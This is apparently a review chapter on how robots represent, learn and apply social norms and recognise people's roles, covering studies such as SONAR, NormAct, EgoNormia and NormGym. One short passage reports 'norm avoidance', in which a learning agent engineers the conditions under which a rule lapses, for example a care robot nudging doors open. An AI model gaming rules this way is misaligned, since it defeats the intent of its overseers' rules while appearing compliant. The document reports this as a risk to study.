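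Alcaraz builds on Neufeld's method, in which the agent learns two estimates for each action, one of the reward and one of the violations it will lead to. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of these. In one example, an autonomous taxi approaches a customer standing by the road. Stopping there has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a parking rule, and driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving to a nearby parking space is worth 60 at 50 km/h and only 40 at 30 km/h, so the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

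Exceptions come from a simulated debate between the parties concerned, here the taxi company and the police. A norm applies unless an argument defeats it. The argument "this vehicle is a taxi" defeats the norm against stopping on the road, but "there is a parking space nearby" defeats that argument, and the norm applies again. A designer can therefore add an exception, or an exception to an exception, without rewriting the norm, which the plain if-then rule did not allow.

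Alcaraz tested the system with a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, under norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. During two million learning steps, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the maximum reward. The grid is much simpler than a street or a care-home corridor.

A strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a penalty, because no reward can justify even a small risk of a violation. Alcaraz offers a variant with a margin of tolerance, which someone also has to choose. If one action has a reward of 10 and no expected violations, and another has a reward of 15 and 0.2 expected violations, the strict agent takes the first and an agent with a margin of 0.3 takes the second.

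In the bedroom-door example, the robot's behavior would depend on how the designer classified delay. If promptness were only part of the reward and entering uninvited were a violation, the strict agent would never go in without an answer, however long it waited. If helping quickly were also a norm, the agent would have to choose between two violations, and the simplest version of the system, which counts all violations equally, would treat them as equally bad. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the norms in such cases, which again raises the question of where the weights come from.

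*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) discusses two difficulties with penalising a learning agent for breaking norms. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital deserves no punishment, so the agent should not receive a penalty for the equivalent. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been broken, are harder. If every breach carries the same penalty, an agent that has already entered uninvited receives no greater penalty for also failing to apologise. The paper suggests penalties that grow with the extent of the violation, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without further help.

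Exceptions also allow a kind of abuse that Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to bring about the circumstances where a norm lapses. For example, if a care robot may enter without knocking whenever a door is open, it might learn to nudge doors open. It would then deprive residents of privacy without ever breaking the rule.

### Vague words

These methods handle "don't stand too close" poorly, because each needs a definite answer to whether the robot is too close. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system that uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and as "medium" to degree 0.2. The rules use ordinary words: if the distance is low, the situation is probably personal, and if the situation is personal, the robot should speak quietly.

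When several rules apply in part, the robot blends their results. Suppose personal situations call for a quiet voice of 40 decibels and social ones for a medium voice of 60. If a situation is personal to degree 0.3 and social to degree 0.7, a simple weighted average gives 54 decibels, although SONAR's actual calculation is more complex. The robot's voice therefore rises gradually as a person moves away. SONAR can also adjust what counts as "low" to the habits it observes, though the researchers tested this only in simulation. Its obligations and prohibitions, such as not changing the subject before greeting someone, apply either fully or not at all.

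Twenty-five adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to a Nao robot running SONAR in December 2022 and performed five tasks in which the robot had to respond appropriately. In the table, success is the share of participants with whom it did so at the right time. Accuracy also accounts for the times it responded at the wrong moment.

| Task | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% | 96% |
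| Deferring to a participant in a captain's hat | 100% | 69% |
| Reassuring someone who tells a secret | 72% | 68% |
| Noticing which object the person is interested in | 52% | 26% |
| Saying goodbye | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 77% | 63% |

The figure for secrets understates the robot's success, because five participants never told one and the robot succeeded with 18 of the other 20. The failure with the hat is more instructive. The robot became deferential at the wrong moment 11 times because its rule required only that a captain's hat be visible, not that anyone be wearing it. Fuzzy logic could not have helped, because the word "hat" was clear enough and the rule lacked a condition.

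The participants also talked to the same robot running as a plain chatbot with the same language model. They rated the SONAR version as more sociable and considerate and its behaviour as more appropriate. According to the paper's abstract, they also trusted it more, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust. The SONAR version also took the initiative in conversation and used more expressive gestures, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference was due to its norms. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote its rules by hand so that none would conflict, which means the experiment did not test conflicts.

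*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a different kind of gradation, in which a number measures how far the robot complies with each norm, so that a controller can correct the robot's behaviour continuously. This suits norms about distance or loudness better than a norm about knocking, because knocking while already opening the door hardly counts as partial compliance.

A designer must distinguish degrees of demand, truth and compliance, even if all three are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. A very strict norm against waking residents remains just as strict when a resident is only half asleep.

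### Cases that nobody wrote down

Each of these systems also has a default for facts it lacks, and designers can easily overlook how much the robot's behaviour depends on it. Ribino and colleagues assume that anything missing from the robot's record of the world is false, so a robot that has not detected an injury proceeds as if there were none. In Alcaraz's system, a norm applies unless the robot can establish an exception. If the rule is "do not enter uninvited unless the resident is hurt", a robot in the corridor cannot establish that she is hurt, so it stays there. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, which they admit is rarely the case.

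Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad concede that nobody can write rules by hand for every situation. Malle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend giving a robot a starting set of norms that it can extend by learning from the people around it.

Even with a complete set of norms, a robot could not choose an action missing from its model. The calculation at the bedroom door compared only knocking and entering, because the model included no other options. Most carers would instead call out "Are you all right?" while reaching for the handle.

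## Can robots learn norms and notice which one applies?

Many norms apply in only one kind of place, so a robot's starting set can't be as short as it could be if most norms held everywhere. Malle and colleagues found that 95% of stated norms applied to a single scene, but they had asked only what people are supposed to do. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, also asked what people are not allowed to do. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type either requirements or prohibitions. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 87.5% appeared in only one scene, compared with 46% of the 80 prohibitions. A robot can therefore apply many prohibitions in more than one place, but it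 has to know where it is before it can tell what people want it to do.

These figures probably exaggerate how specific norms are to each scene. In a second experiment, 100 people saw a scene and a list of actions and said whether each norm applied. Nearly everyone accepted the requirements that others had listed for that scene, but people also accepted about half of the requirements from other scenes. Somebody given a minute to list a library's norms will probably write "read" and "whisper" but leave out "wear shoes", which they would agree with if asked and which a robot also needs to know.

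### How a scene calls up a norm

In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues describe two ways in which a robot could work out from what it sees which norms apply. In the first, it collects clues until one context is likely enough, then activates all the norms for that context. Suppose a care robot finds a dozen residents sitting silently in the lounge, which nine times out of ten means a quiz and one time out of ten a memorial service. Dark clothes are eight times as likely at a service as at a quiz, and flowers are four and a half times as likely. If the two clues are independent, seeing both raises the probability of a service from 10% to 80%. The robot should then follow the norms for a service and stop offering biscuits.

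In the second model, single features activate single norms. Someone giving a speech activates a norm of silence, and another person's phone activates a norm against touching it. The robot relies on features that tend to occur together, so that the norms they activate add up to the right set. It never classifies the occasion itself.

A robot that first identifies the context gets a whole set of norms wrong at once if it mistakes the service for a quiz. A robot that reacts to single features makes smaller mistakes, but may make them often. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's robot, for example, became deferential when it saw a captain's hat that nobody was wearing. Malle and colleagues suggest combining the two models, so that the robot uses a few activated norms to narrow down the context and uses the likely context to decide what else to look for. When they wrote, nobody knew which model describes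 people better.

They also judged that no machine of the time could understand a scene well enough for either model. Programs could classify objects, but recognising that a particular person in a particular role was doing something in a particular place was "currently out of reach". Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can now describe such scenes, and researchers can test whether they draw the right conclusions from them.

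### What a robot can learn from watching people

A robot also has to learn the norms. Malle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence for them: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval.

Instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm, but few norms appear on signs, and people seldom state the rest aloud. Behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret, because a common habit need not be a norm. One clue that a behaviour follows a norm is uniformity. Customers at an ice-cream stand all queue in much the same way, but they eat what they bought in all sorts of ways. Another clue is that each customer would rather be served at once but waits, which benefits the others.

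Watching people is a particularly poor way to learn prohibitions, because when everyone obeys a prohibition, there is nothing to see. A robot could observe a care home for a year without learning that it must not open residents' letters. It could learn this from people's disapproval, and judge from the strength of their reaction how much they care, but only after somebody had opened a letter. Approval helps less, because people rarely praise anyone for merely following a norm such as standing in line.

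Learning algorithms have the same problems. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's goals from their actions and the rewards they receive. Unless it also accounts for roles, it may misclassify a teacher as breaking classroom rules because she doesn't behave like the pupils. Ordinary reinforcement learning could use scolding as a penalty, but the robot would have to offend people in order to learn. Malle and colleagues also object that such methods teach a robot how to behave without giving it a representation of the norm, so it could not explain its behaviour or recognise that two norms conflict.

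In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle proposed that robots could make up for the shortage of examples by watching films and television, with people helping them to label normal behaviour, violations and reactions. He also expected robots to have limited roles, so each would need fewer norms. A robot that cares for older people, for example, does not have to know how to behave in a kindergarten.

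### Practice before the first day at work

The 2020 paper by Malle and colleagues proposes a design method that combines built-in and learned norms. For a robot that will assist nurses, researchers first collect norms from the community where it will work, using interviews, training materials, hospital manuals and experiments like the two described above. They compile these norms into a *Starting Norm Base*, which assigns them to perhaps a dozen broad contexts, such as the hallway, the break room and a patient's room.

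A program without a body then uses these norms to plan, and people from the community correct it in a *Norm Learning Game*. A teacher might tell the program that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants Ms Jones's medication taken to her room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can tell it that it has misunderstood the context, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong priority, for instance by entering through an open door before announcing itself.

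Through such corrections, the robot learns to recognize more specific contexts. It may begin with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learn to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medicine. Later rounds of the game use photographs, video and virtual reality, and the robot starts work only after it has proved reliable.

The game avoids the difficulty with prohibitions, because the program can propose something outrageous without upsetting a patient. But in the simplest version the teacher states the context, so the program gets no practice in recognising it. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full method when they published it.

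### Judging a scene

Multimodal models have a great deal of knowledge that nobody had to collect by hand, and they answer questions about familiar norms well. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about knocking, littering, queuing, being punctual and offering a seat to an older person. The models answered eight questions about each, including what the norm was, whether someone had broken it and whether anyone had scolded the offender. Average accuracy was 95.3% for the stories and 83.6% for the comic strips. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 98.75% and 92.5%.

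The models were least accurate on stories about *metanorms*, norms about how people should respond to a violation. In these stories, a bystander reproaches others for letting an offence pass. Median accuracy was 75%, compared with 95.8% for stories about ordinary violations. A robot designed to learn from people's disapproval would need to understand such exchanges.

The test was still easy. The norms were among the best known, half of the questions asked how the characters had reacted, and none asked what somebody should do next.

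*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognize which norm applies, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 video clips filmed from the point of view of someone taking part in an activity. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first. A model had to pick both the most appropriate action and the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for humans.

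Gemini's score fell to 22.1% when it got the questions without the video, so it was clearly using the video. Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks. Perception accounted for fewer than a quarter of the errors, and over 70% came from poor reasoning about norms. The models often judged an action sensible when it wasn't, and the more capable ones increasingly misjudged which of two norms should take precedence.

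The choice of questions explains much of the gap between 95% and 54%. Rezaei and colleagues looked for conflicts between norms and removed questions that a model could answer without the video. A robot making ordinary deliveries would meet fewer such conflicts. All their annotators were from the United States, so some answers marked wrong might be right elsewhere. The models in both studies are also old now.

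### When nobody mentions the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models can answer questions about manners yet fail to follow them when planning a robot's actions, for example by not returning a borrowed mop. It used 550 simulated scenarios, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The model received an ordinary goal, a first-person picture with a map identifying the objects in it, and a list of available actions, such as walking to an object, taking it or speaking to someone. In every scenario, the model could reach the goal whether it followed or broke an unstated norm.

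For example, the robot is visiting a friend, who asks for help finding a ball. The ball is in somebody's bedroom, and the door is open. With a suitable plan, the robot can help without breaking the norm by pointing to the ball or telling the friend where it is. If the robot walks in and picks the ball up, it reaches the goal but breaks the norm.

The test covered three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Together they reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials, but followed the norm in only 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

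Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenarios with hints. A reminder of the general category, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised norm compliance to 43.9%. Stating the actual rule, such as to use the crosswalk, raised it to 63.8%. The share of plans that satisfied both the norm and the goal rose to 34.5% and then 50.6%. The effect varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Kept norm, no hint | Kept norm, category hint | Kept norm, rule stated | Kept norm and reached goal, rule stated |
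|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting someone pass | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Leaving a host's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 47.3% |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 42.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Washing up after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.7% |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a planner can't recognise a norm. In the washing-up task, the planner's stated goal is to eat some bread because it is hungry, and it has to wash the bowl afterwards without being asked. Every planner's instructions included a sample plan for fetching bread, which ended once the robot had the bread. That may have encouraged the planners to stop there.

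A high compliance score can also be misleading. The rule about belongings forbids taking anything, so a planner that does nothing complies perfectly. The share of plans that satisfy both requirements is therefore the better measure.

### Why the remaining failures become trade-offs

The strangest result in the table is for interrupting. The robot is lost and has to ask for directions while two people are talking and someone else is standing alone. When given the rule, the planners interrupted less often, but the share of plans that both avoided interrupting and got directions fell from 56.0% with no hint to 42.7%. In half of the trials, they followed the norm but failed to get directions, presumably because they approached nobody.

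Zhao and colleagues used another model to assign a cause to each failure. Failing to think of the norm accounted for 47.3% of all trials without a hint, 32.8% with the category hint and 12.5% with the rule. Failing to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 18.0% and then 21.9%. A human checker agreed with 97 of 120 sampled labels but could see them while checking, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. The scores show a similar trend, with plans that kept the norm but missed the goal rising from 4.4% of trials to 13.2%.

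This is partly because a planner can have trouble balancing a norm against its goal only once it has identified the norm, so better hints turn some oversights into trade-offs. The form of the rule probably matters too. Malle and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a prohibition excludes actions without suggesting what to do instead. The planner could easily obey "Don't interrupt people who are talking" by staying silent, but "ask the person standing alone" would have given it a way to reach its goal.

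### Describing the scene or looking up the rules

To find out what kind of help works, Zhao and colleagues gave one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, three more kinds of hint. The first was a written description of the relevant facts in the scene, such as a visible marked crossing. The second was a set of five general norms from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms that gives the setting for each behaviour and labels it taboo, expected or normal. A search program selected the five based on the task, the visible objects and the location. A small model, NormPredictor, wrote the third based on the picture.

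| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached goal | Kept norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description worked almost as well as the rule. Gemini evidently had most of the rules already and could supply the right one when given the facts that made it relevant. General norms did little because the planner still had to work out which one applied, for example by connecting one of five rules about streets with the white stripes in the corner of the picture.

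Both results need qualification. The descriptions were not purely factual. The one for the bedroom task included an instruction to consider whether the planner should go in, which nearly gives the rule away. Nobody checked whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant, so a poor search may partly explain the result. Retrieval did better in Rezaei and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% with five worked examples from similar situations, but only to 41.3% with random examples. Unlike a general rule, a similar case shows how a norm applies to a scene.

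NormPredictor is a more practical remedy, since no human has to write the hints. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 artificial pictures, and it identified the right norm in 67.3% of the scenarios. When they gave it only the goal, without the picture, the share of plans that satisfied both requirements fell from 46.0% to 15.8%. That is lower than with no hint at all, so a hint about the wrong norm can evidently do more harm than giving none.

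NormAct's scenes are artificial and short, with at most three rounds of planning, and the planner chooses actions like "take the mop" without controlling an arm. Zhao and colleagues do not present its norms as universal. They confirmed that every scenario has a plan satisfying both requirements, but this does not show that most people would follow that plan. The three planners now have successors, and a different test gives some idea of how well those perform.

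### Learning a rule that nobody could guess

A new employee at a care home soon picks up unwritten customs, such as who may change the television channel. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the same. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that a model could not succeed by remembering human customs. Some norms restrict which door people may use, while others require them to move and wait in a certain rhythm, queue in a zigzag, or leave certain seats for people wearing a particular colour of shirt.

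The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café or a post office. Five to nine others are going about their business there, and at least one of them breaks the norm. Anyone who breaks it is marked with a red cross for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and write down its answer. It then has to use that answer to complete new errands without ever breaking the norm.

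| | Errand completed without a violation | Average share of errand completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt for each norm | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol could obey the norms once it knew them, but it couldn't discover them. Opus 5 scored 51.3% in an unfamiliar layout, nearly as high as in the familiar one, so it could usually apply a norm elsewhere once it had learned it. The human score overstates typical performance because it uses the best of about four attempts at each of 25 norms.

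The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved less after they saw someone else break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished but gave up the belief only when it received a red cross itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, sometimes in combination with learning from their own mistakes.

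The design of the test may have made this worse, because the models kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so evidence of compliance soon disappeared. But this can't be the whole explanation, since with 173 moves in 56 steps, about 30 counterexamples were in view at any time.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on other norms of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other people's behaviour.

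A real care home would be harder because nobody there displays a red cross, residents may be too polite to complain, and several norms apply at once. A robot that learns only from its own mistakes would also intrude on or offend residents each time it learned something.

### Knowing, noticing or acting?

Models usually know the familiar norms they fail to follow. They can explain why people queue, and Gemini could infer most of NormAct's rules from a few relevant facts. Without a hint, the most common failure was not noticing that a norm applied.

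Noticing the relevant norm is only part of the difficulty. Stating the rule raised the rate at which NormAct's planners both kept the norm and reached the goal from 20.3% to 50.6%, so they still failed about half the time. Zhao and colleagues emphasise noticing, but their results support that emphasis only for compliance. A robot that also has to reach its goal needs to get better at acting on a norm at least as much as at noticing it.

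It is unclear how far newer models have closed this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in Li and colleagues' test when it knew the norm, but it could only move in four directions or wait, so it had few ways to follow the norm clumsily.

With local norms, the robot fails earlier, because it does not know the rule. This is fairly easy to fix. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm doubled its success rate, while training the small model on similar norms helped little. If a care home wants its robot to use only the left-hand door, the staff should tell it so on the first day.

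## How does a robot recognise people's roles?

A robot can't apply even a clear rule if the rule mentions a role the robot can't recognise. Suppose hospital ward staff tell their robot to discuss a patient's medicines only with the patient and the nurses looking after him. Somebody stops the robot and asks which tablets Mr Novak is having tonight. The robot has to work out whether this person is a nurse, Mr Novak or a visitor. It also has to know its own role towards them, because a robot that assists nurses has different duties from one that guides visitors.

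Under ordinary hospital norms, the same question might call for these responses:

| Who asks | Robot that assists the nurses | Robot that guides visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Novak's nurse | Answers | Refers her to the ward's records |
| Mr Novak | Answers, but leaves any change of dose to the nurse | Calls a nurse |
| A visitor | Declines, unless Mr Novak has agreed | Offers to take her to the ward's desk |

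A robot needs to know more than a person's job title, since a nurse from another ward may have no more right to the answer than a visitor. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat the social context of an interaction as including people's roles and their relationships, such as who has authority over whom. Other norms still apply while the robot answers. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) point out that stopping in the middle of a busy hospital hallway is a poor way to return a greeting.

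### Places, uniforms and faces

Place is a convenient cue because a robot usually needs to know where it is anyway. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, combined a planner with a laser scanner that recognises rooms. The robot's task was to report who was in a room. For a corridor, a lab and a study room, the planner produced a plan to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and report. For a washroom, where a norm forbade pictures, it found no acceptable plan and identified the conflict between taking a picture and being in a washroom. The researchers used recorded scans, and the robot did not carry out the plans.

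A robot can only sometimes infer a person's role from where they are. Somebody behind the nurses' station probably works there, but nurses, patients and visitors all use the corridor. Clothing can help to tell them apart, although nurses, doctors and porters may all wear similar scrubs.

A robot can look up a person's role if it knows who they are. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's system uses face recognition and microphones to record which person said hello. A hospital could link such a system to the staff rota, which would also show whether a nurse was on duty. But if a face matched nobody on the rota, the robot couldn't tell from the rota whether it might belong to a visitor or to an agency nurse on her first day.

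Behaviour gives weaker clues. Somebody pushing a medicine trolley probably works on the ward, and somebody reading every door sign probably doesn't. The robot would often do better to ask "Are you looking after Mr Novak?" and, if the person is asking about medicines, to ask for a staff badge too.

*Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (2017) describes a working system that sorts people by what they need instead of by their job. The robot waits near an entrance and watches an area three metres in front of it. It guides pedestrians to the stairs and people with mobility aids to the lift, and adjusts its speed to suit them. It chose the right category and destination in all 13 test runs, although some people first had to move because they were too close or outside the watched area.

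The people in these tests came from the researchers' own lab and had instructions to follow. Thirteen runs are also too few to establish a low error rate, since a system that was right only 80% of the time would get all 13 right about one time in 18. The task was also easier than recognising a nurse. A camera can see a walking frame, which is closely related to the help a person needs, but it can't see the training and employment that make someone a nurse.

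### Changing norms with the robot's own role

A robot usually can't infer its own role from its surroundings. Somebody has to assign it, and the assignment may change during the day. A focus-group study, *Exploring the Use of Social Robots to Prepare Children for Radiological Procedures* (2025), identified three possible roles for a robot in one hospital: guiding families to the waiting room, entertaining them there, or assisting the radiographer by explaining the procedure. The robot should try to attract every family in the room when it is entertaining, but it shouldn't draw an audience when it is assisting the radiographer and discussing one child's scan.

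*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) proposes a way to change a robot's norms without rebuilding the robot. In its framework, an *institution* describes a type of social situation, such as a sale, and attaches obligations, prohibitions and permissions to the roles in it. The framework links these abstract roles to the robot and its surroundings.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) applies the idea to a robot called Robby, whose goal is to get a pack of batteries. The paper's "Store" institution has one role, Buyer, and two actions, getting goods and paying. The norms require the buyer to take the goods and then pay for them at the proper place. If Robby were restocking the shelves instead, it could carry batteries past the till without breaking a norm.

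One robot could work as a waiter at lunchtime and a babysitter in the evening. As a waiter, it should normally bring a second dessert to anyone who orders one, but as a babysitter it should first consider what the parents have allowed.

Newer designs describe roles in ordinary language. In *RobotEQ* (2026), each role has its own document covering nine subjects, including physical contact, privacy and timing. A language model drafts the document, experts revise it, and the system adds it to the robot's prompt when needed. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) sketches a childcare robot, Rosie, that has general norms and asks a language model whether a particular request would break one. Rosie then stores the more specific norm for future use. If Rosie also had to educate the child, it would need more norms, such as which books suit the family's culture.

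All these designs can specify what a babysitter should do, but the robot must still determine that it is currently the babysitter and which person in the room is the child.

### Refusals that mention roles

Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, attach norms to pairs of roles, because a teacher's duties to a student differ from her duties to a colleague. One of their norms, for a Nao robot teaching a student called Jesse, looks roughly like this:

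*Jesse is taking an exam* and *Nao is Jesse's teacher* → F(*Nao gives Jesse the answer*)

F marks the action as forbidden. Before acting, the program looks for prohibitions that match the action and whose conditions are all in its store of facts. It does not perceive anyone's role, so facts about roles must come from another source.

Because the norm includes both a role and a context, the program can mention either when it refuses. It can simply tell Jesse that it cannot give the answer, or it can add that Jesse is taking an exam, that a good teacher should not give students answers, or both. In an online experiment, 120 people each watched four short videos of a robot refusing a command. They then rated how far they trusted the robot, how intelligent it seemed and how well they understood its decisions. Overall, a bare refusal did worst, but the most useful explanation varied:

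| Robot's role | Command it refused | What improved the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, its supervisor, to take out the trash | Mentioning the role |
| Teacher | Give a student an exam answer | Mentioning the exam |
| Teammate | Fetch a toolbox that Sam is using | Mentioning either |
| Friend | Hide a meeting from Alex | Neither, except that people felt they understood the robot better |

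Wen and colleagues suggest that some of the reasons given were unconvincing. Being "in the workplace" doesn't explain why a robot can't give Riley a task, and "because you are my student" may even imply that the robot would help someone else's student to cheat. They reject the explanation that people dislike a robot that uses its authority over them, because participants had no objection when the teacher robot mentioned both its role and the exam.

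The ward robot has the same problem. If it tells the visitor "I can't discuss this because you're a visitor", she may conclude that any member of staff could have the information. "Mr Novak hasn't agreed to share this" is more accurate and lets her know she could ask him to agree.

The experiment used only one command for each role, so it can't separate the effect of the role from that of the command. The participants also didn't know the roles beforehand. A nurse who already knows that the robot is her assistant might find the reminder tiresome.

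### Confucian roles and general rules

Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) give this use of roles a philosophical basis in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*. They argue that designers of moral robots have relied mainly on general principles, which work poorly across the variety of situations robots face. They propose Confucian role ethics as an additional source of guidance. In this view, obligations come from a person's relationships with others, and people become good by living out their roles well and reflecting on them together.

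Under a general rule against revealing private information, the robot has done its duty once it refuses the visitor. In role ethics, what the robot owes her also matters. She may be a daughter trying to look after her father, and a good assistant would help her, perhaps by offering to ask him or find his nurse.

Classical Confucianism has five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues note that not all of these fit robots and that some impose sexist hierarchies. They suggest replacements such as owner and owned, expert and novice, supervisor and subordinate, teammates, and friends.

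Western philosophers have also derived duties from roles. Tim Dare gives the example of taking his child to an emergency department. He knows nothing about the doctor who will treat the child, but he knows what to expect because he knows what emergency doctors are supposed to do. A visitor who meets an unfamiliar robot could rely on its role in the same way, if she can tell what it is.

The main objection is that roles can entrench hierarchy. The philosopher Kathleen Higgins worries that strong pressure to conform to roles could oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who performs a role in an unusual way. Christine Swanton argues that a role is not necessarily good, even if most of a community approves of it. For example, if junior staff on a hospital ward never contradict the consultant, a robot that learned to be a good subordinate there might not point out a wrong dose.

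Peimin Ni replies that in Confucian role ethics, right and wrong depend on the particular interactions of the people involved, not on a fixed, general idea of each role. Zhu and colleagues draw on this view to suggest that a companion robot should begin with the general duties of a companion, then refine or drop some of them as it learns more about its owner.

This answers the worry about rigid roles better than the worry about hierarchy, because a robot that learned from daily life on that ward would learn to keep quiet. Daniel Bell's more modest position is more helpful with hierarchy. He thinks roles constrain what people should do, but standards outside the roles, such as human rights, take precedence. A designer who accepts this can rank a patient's safety above deference to the consultant.

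Someone still has to choose those standards, and Wen and colleagues warn that the norms in a system like theirs may represent only the values of people in power. They call for ways to collect norms from marginalised groups too. On a ward, that would mean asking patients and cleaners as well as consultants.

### Which roles do people want robots to hold?

People may not see a robot in the role its owner assigned. Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, interviewed three people about a video in which a robot with dog-like behaviour carried things for its owner. A man who had grown up with dogs kept comparing the robot unfavourably with real ones. A woman with arthritis ignored the dog-like behaviour and considered how useful and easy to use the robot would be.

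Syrdal then wrote a short questionnaire and tried it on visitors to an exhibition at the Science Gallery in Dublin. The visitors rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to interact with a robot as a friend, colleague, servant, tool or pet. The abstract gives the sample as 400, but the results list 211 men and 214 women.

The answers formed two main dimensions. People who wanted a friend also tended to want a colleague (a correlation of 0.62), and Syrdal called this dimension *equality*. Those who wanted a servant were more likely to want a tool (0.37), and Syrdal called this dimension *control*. "Pet" was related to both but formed a third dimension.

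Wanting equality with a robot and wanting control over it are largely separate preferences. The correlation between wanting a friend and wanting a servant was only −0.09, so a robot shouldn't rule out that a person who gives it orders also wants friendly conversation.

In a separate experiment, people who saw the robot more as a social equal preferred it to approach from the front, while those who saw it more as a tool preferred a less obtrusive angle. The Dublin results may not apply to a hospital, because the visitors were young (24.8 on average) and had chosen to attend an exhibition that included robots. The question also didn't specify a type of robot or a place, and someone who wants a robot friend at home may well prefer a tool when they are ill.

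A role can also change which decision people approve of. In earlier studies of a runaway mine train, people blamed a human repairman more for diverting the train and killing one miner than for letting it kill four. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) instead examined an assistant who only advised the repairman. People trusted and liked both human and robot advisers more when they recommended diverting the train. An adviser evidently faces different expectations from the person who has to act. The comparison is rough, though, because the earlier studies measured blame, and the new one found no clear effect of the advice on blame.

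### Misread roles, stereotypes and double roles

A robot needs to be surer of someone's role when a mistake would do more harm. It can give anyone directions to the toilets. But if revealing Mr Novak's medicines to a stranger is 50 times as bad as making a nurse show her badge, the robot should answer without checking only when the chance that it is talking to a stranger is below 2%, and seeing a uniform from across a corridor will rarely make it that certain.

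A robot without better evidence of people's roles could guess from stereotypes. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023) covers systems that estimate age and gender from faces, so this is technically possible. In a hypothetical group of 100 people in scrubs, 70 are nurses (60 women and 10 men) and 30 are doctors (15 women and 15 men). A robot that takes everyone for a nurse is right about 70 of them. One that takes the women for nurses and the men for doctors is right about 75, but it misreads every female doctor and every male nurse, every day. Reading their badges would work better and treat everyone alike.

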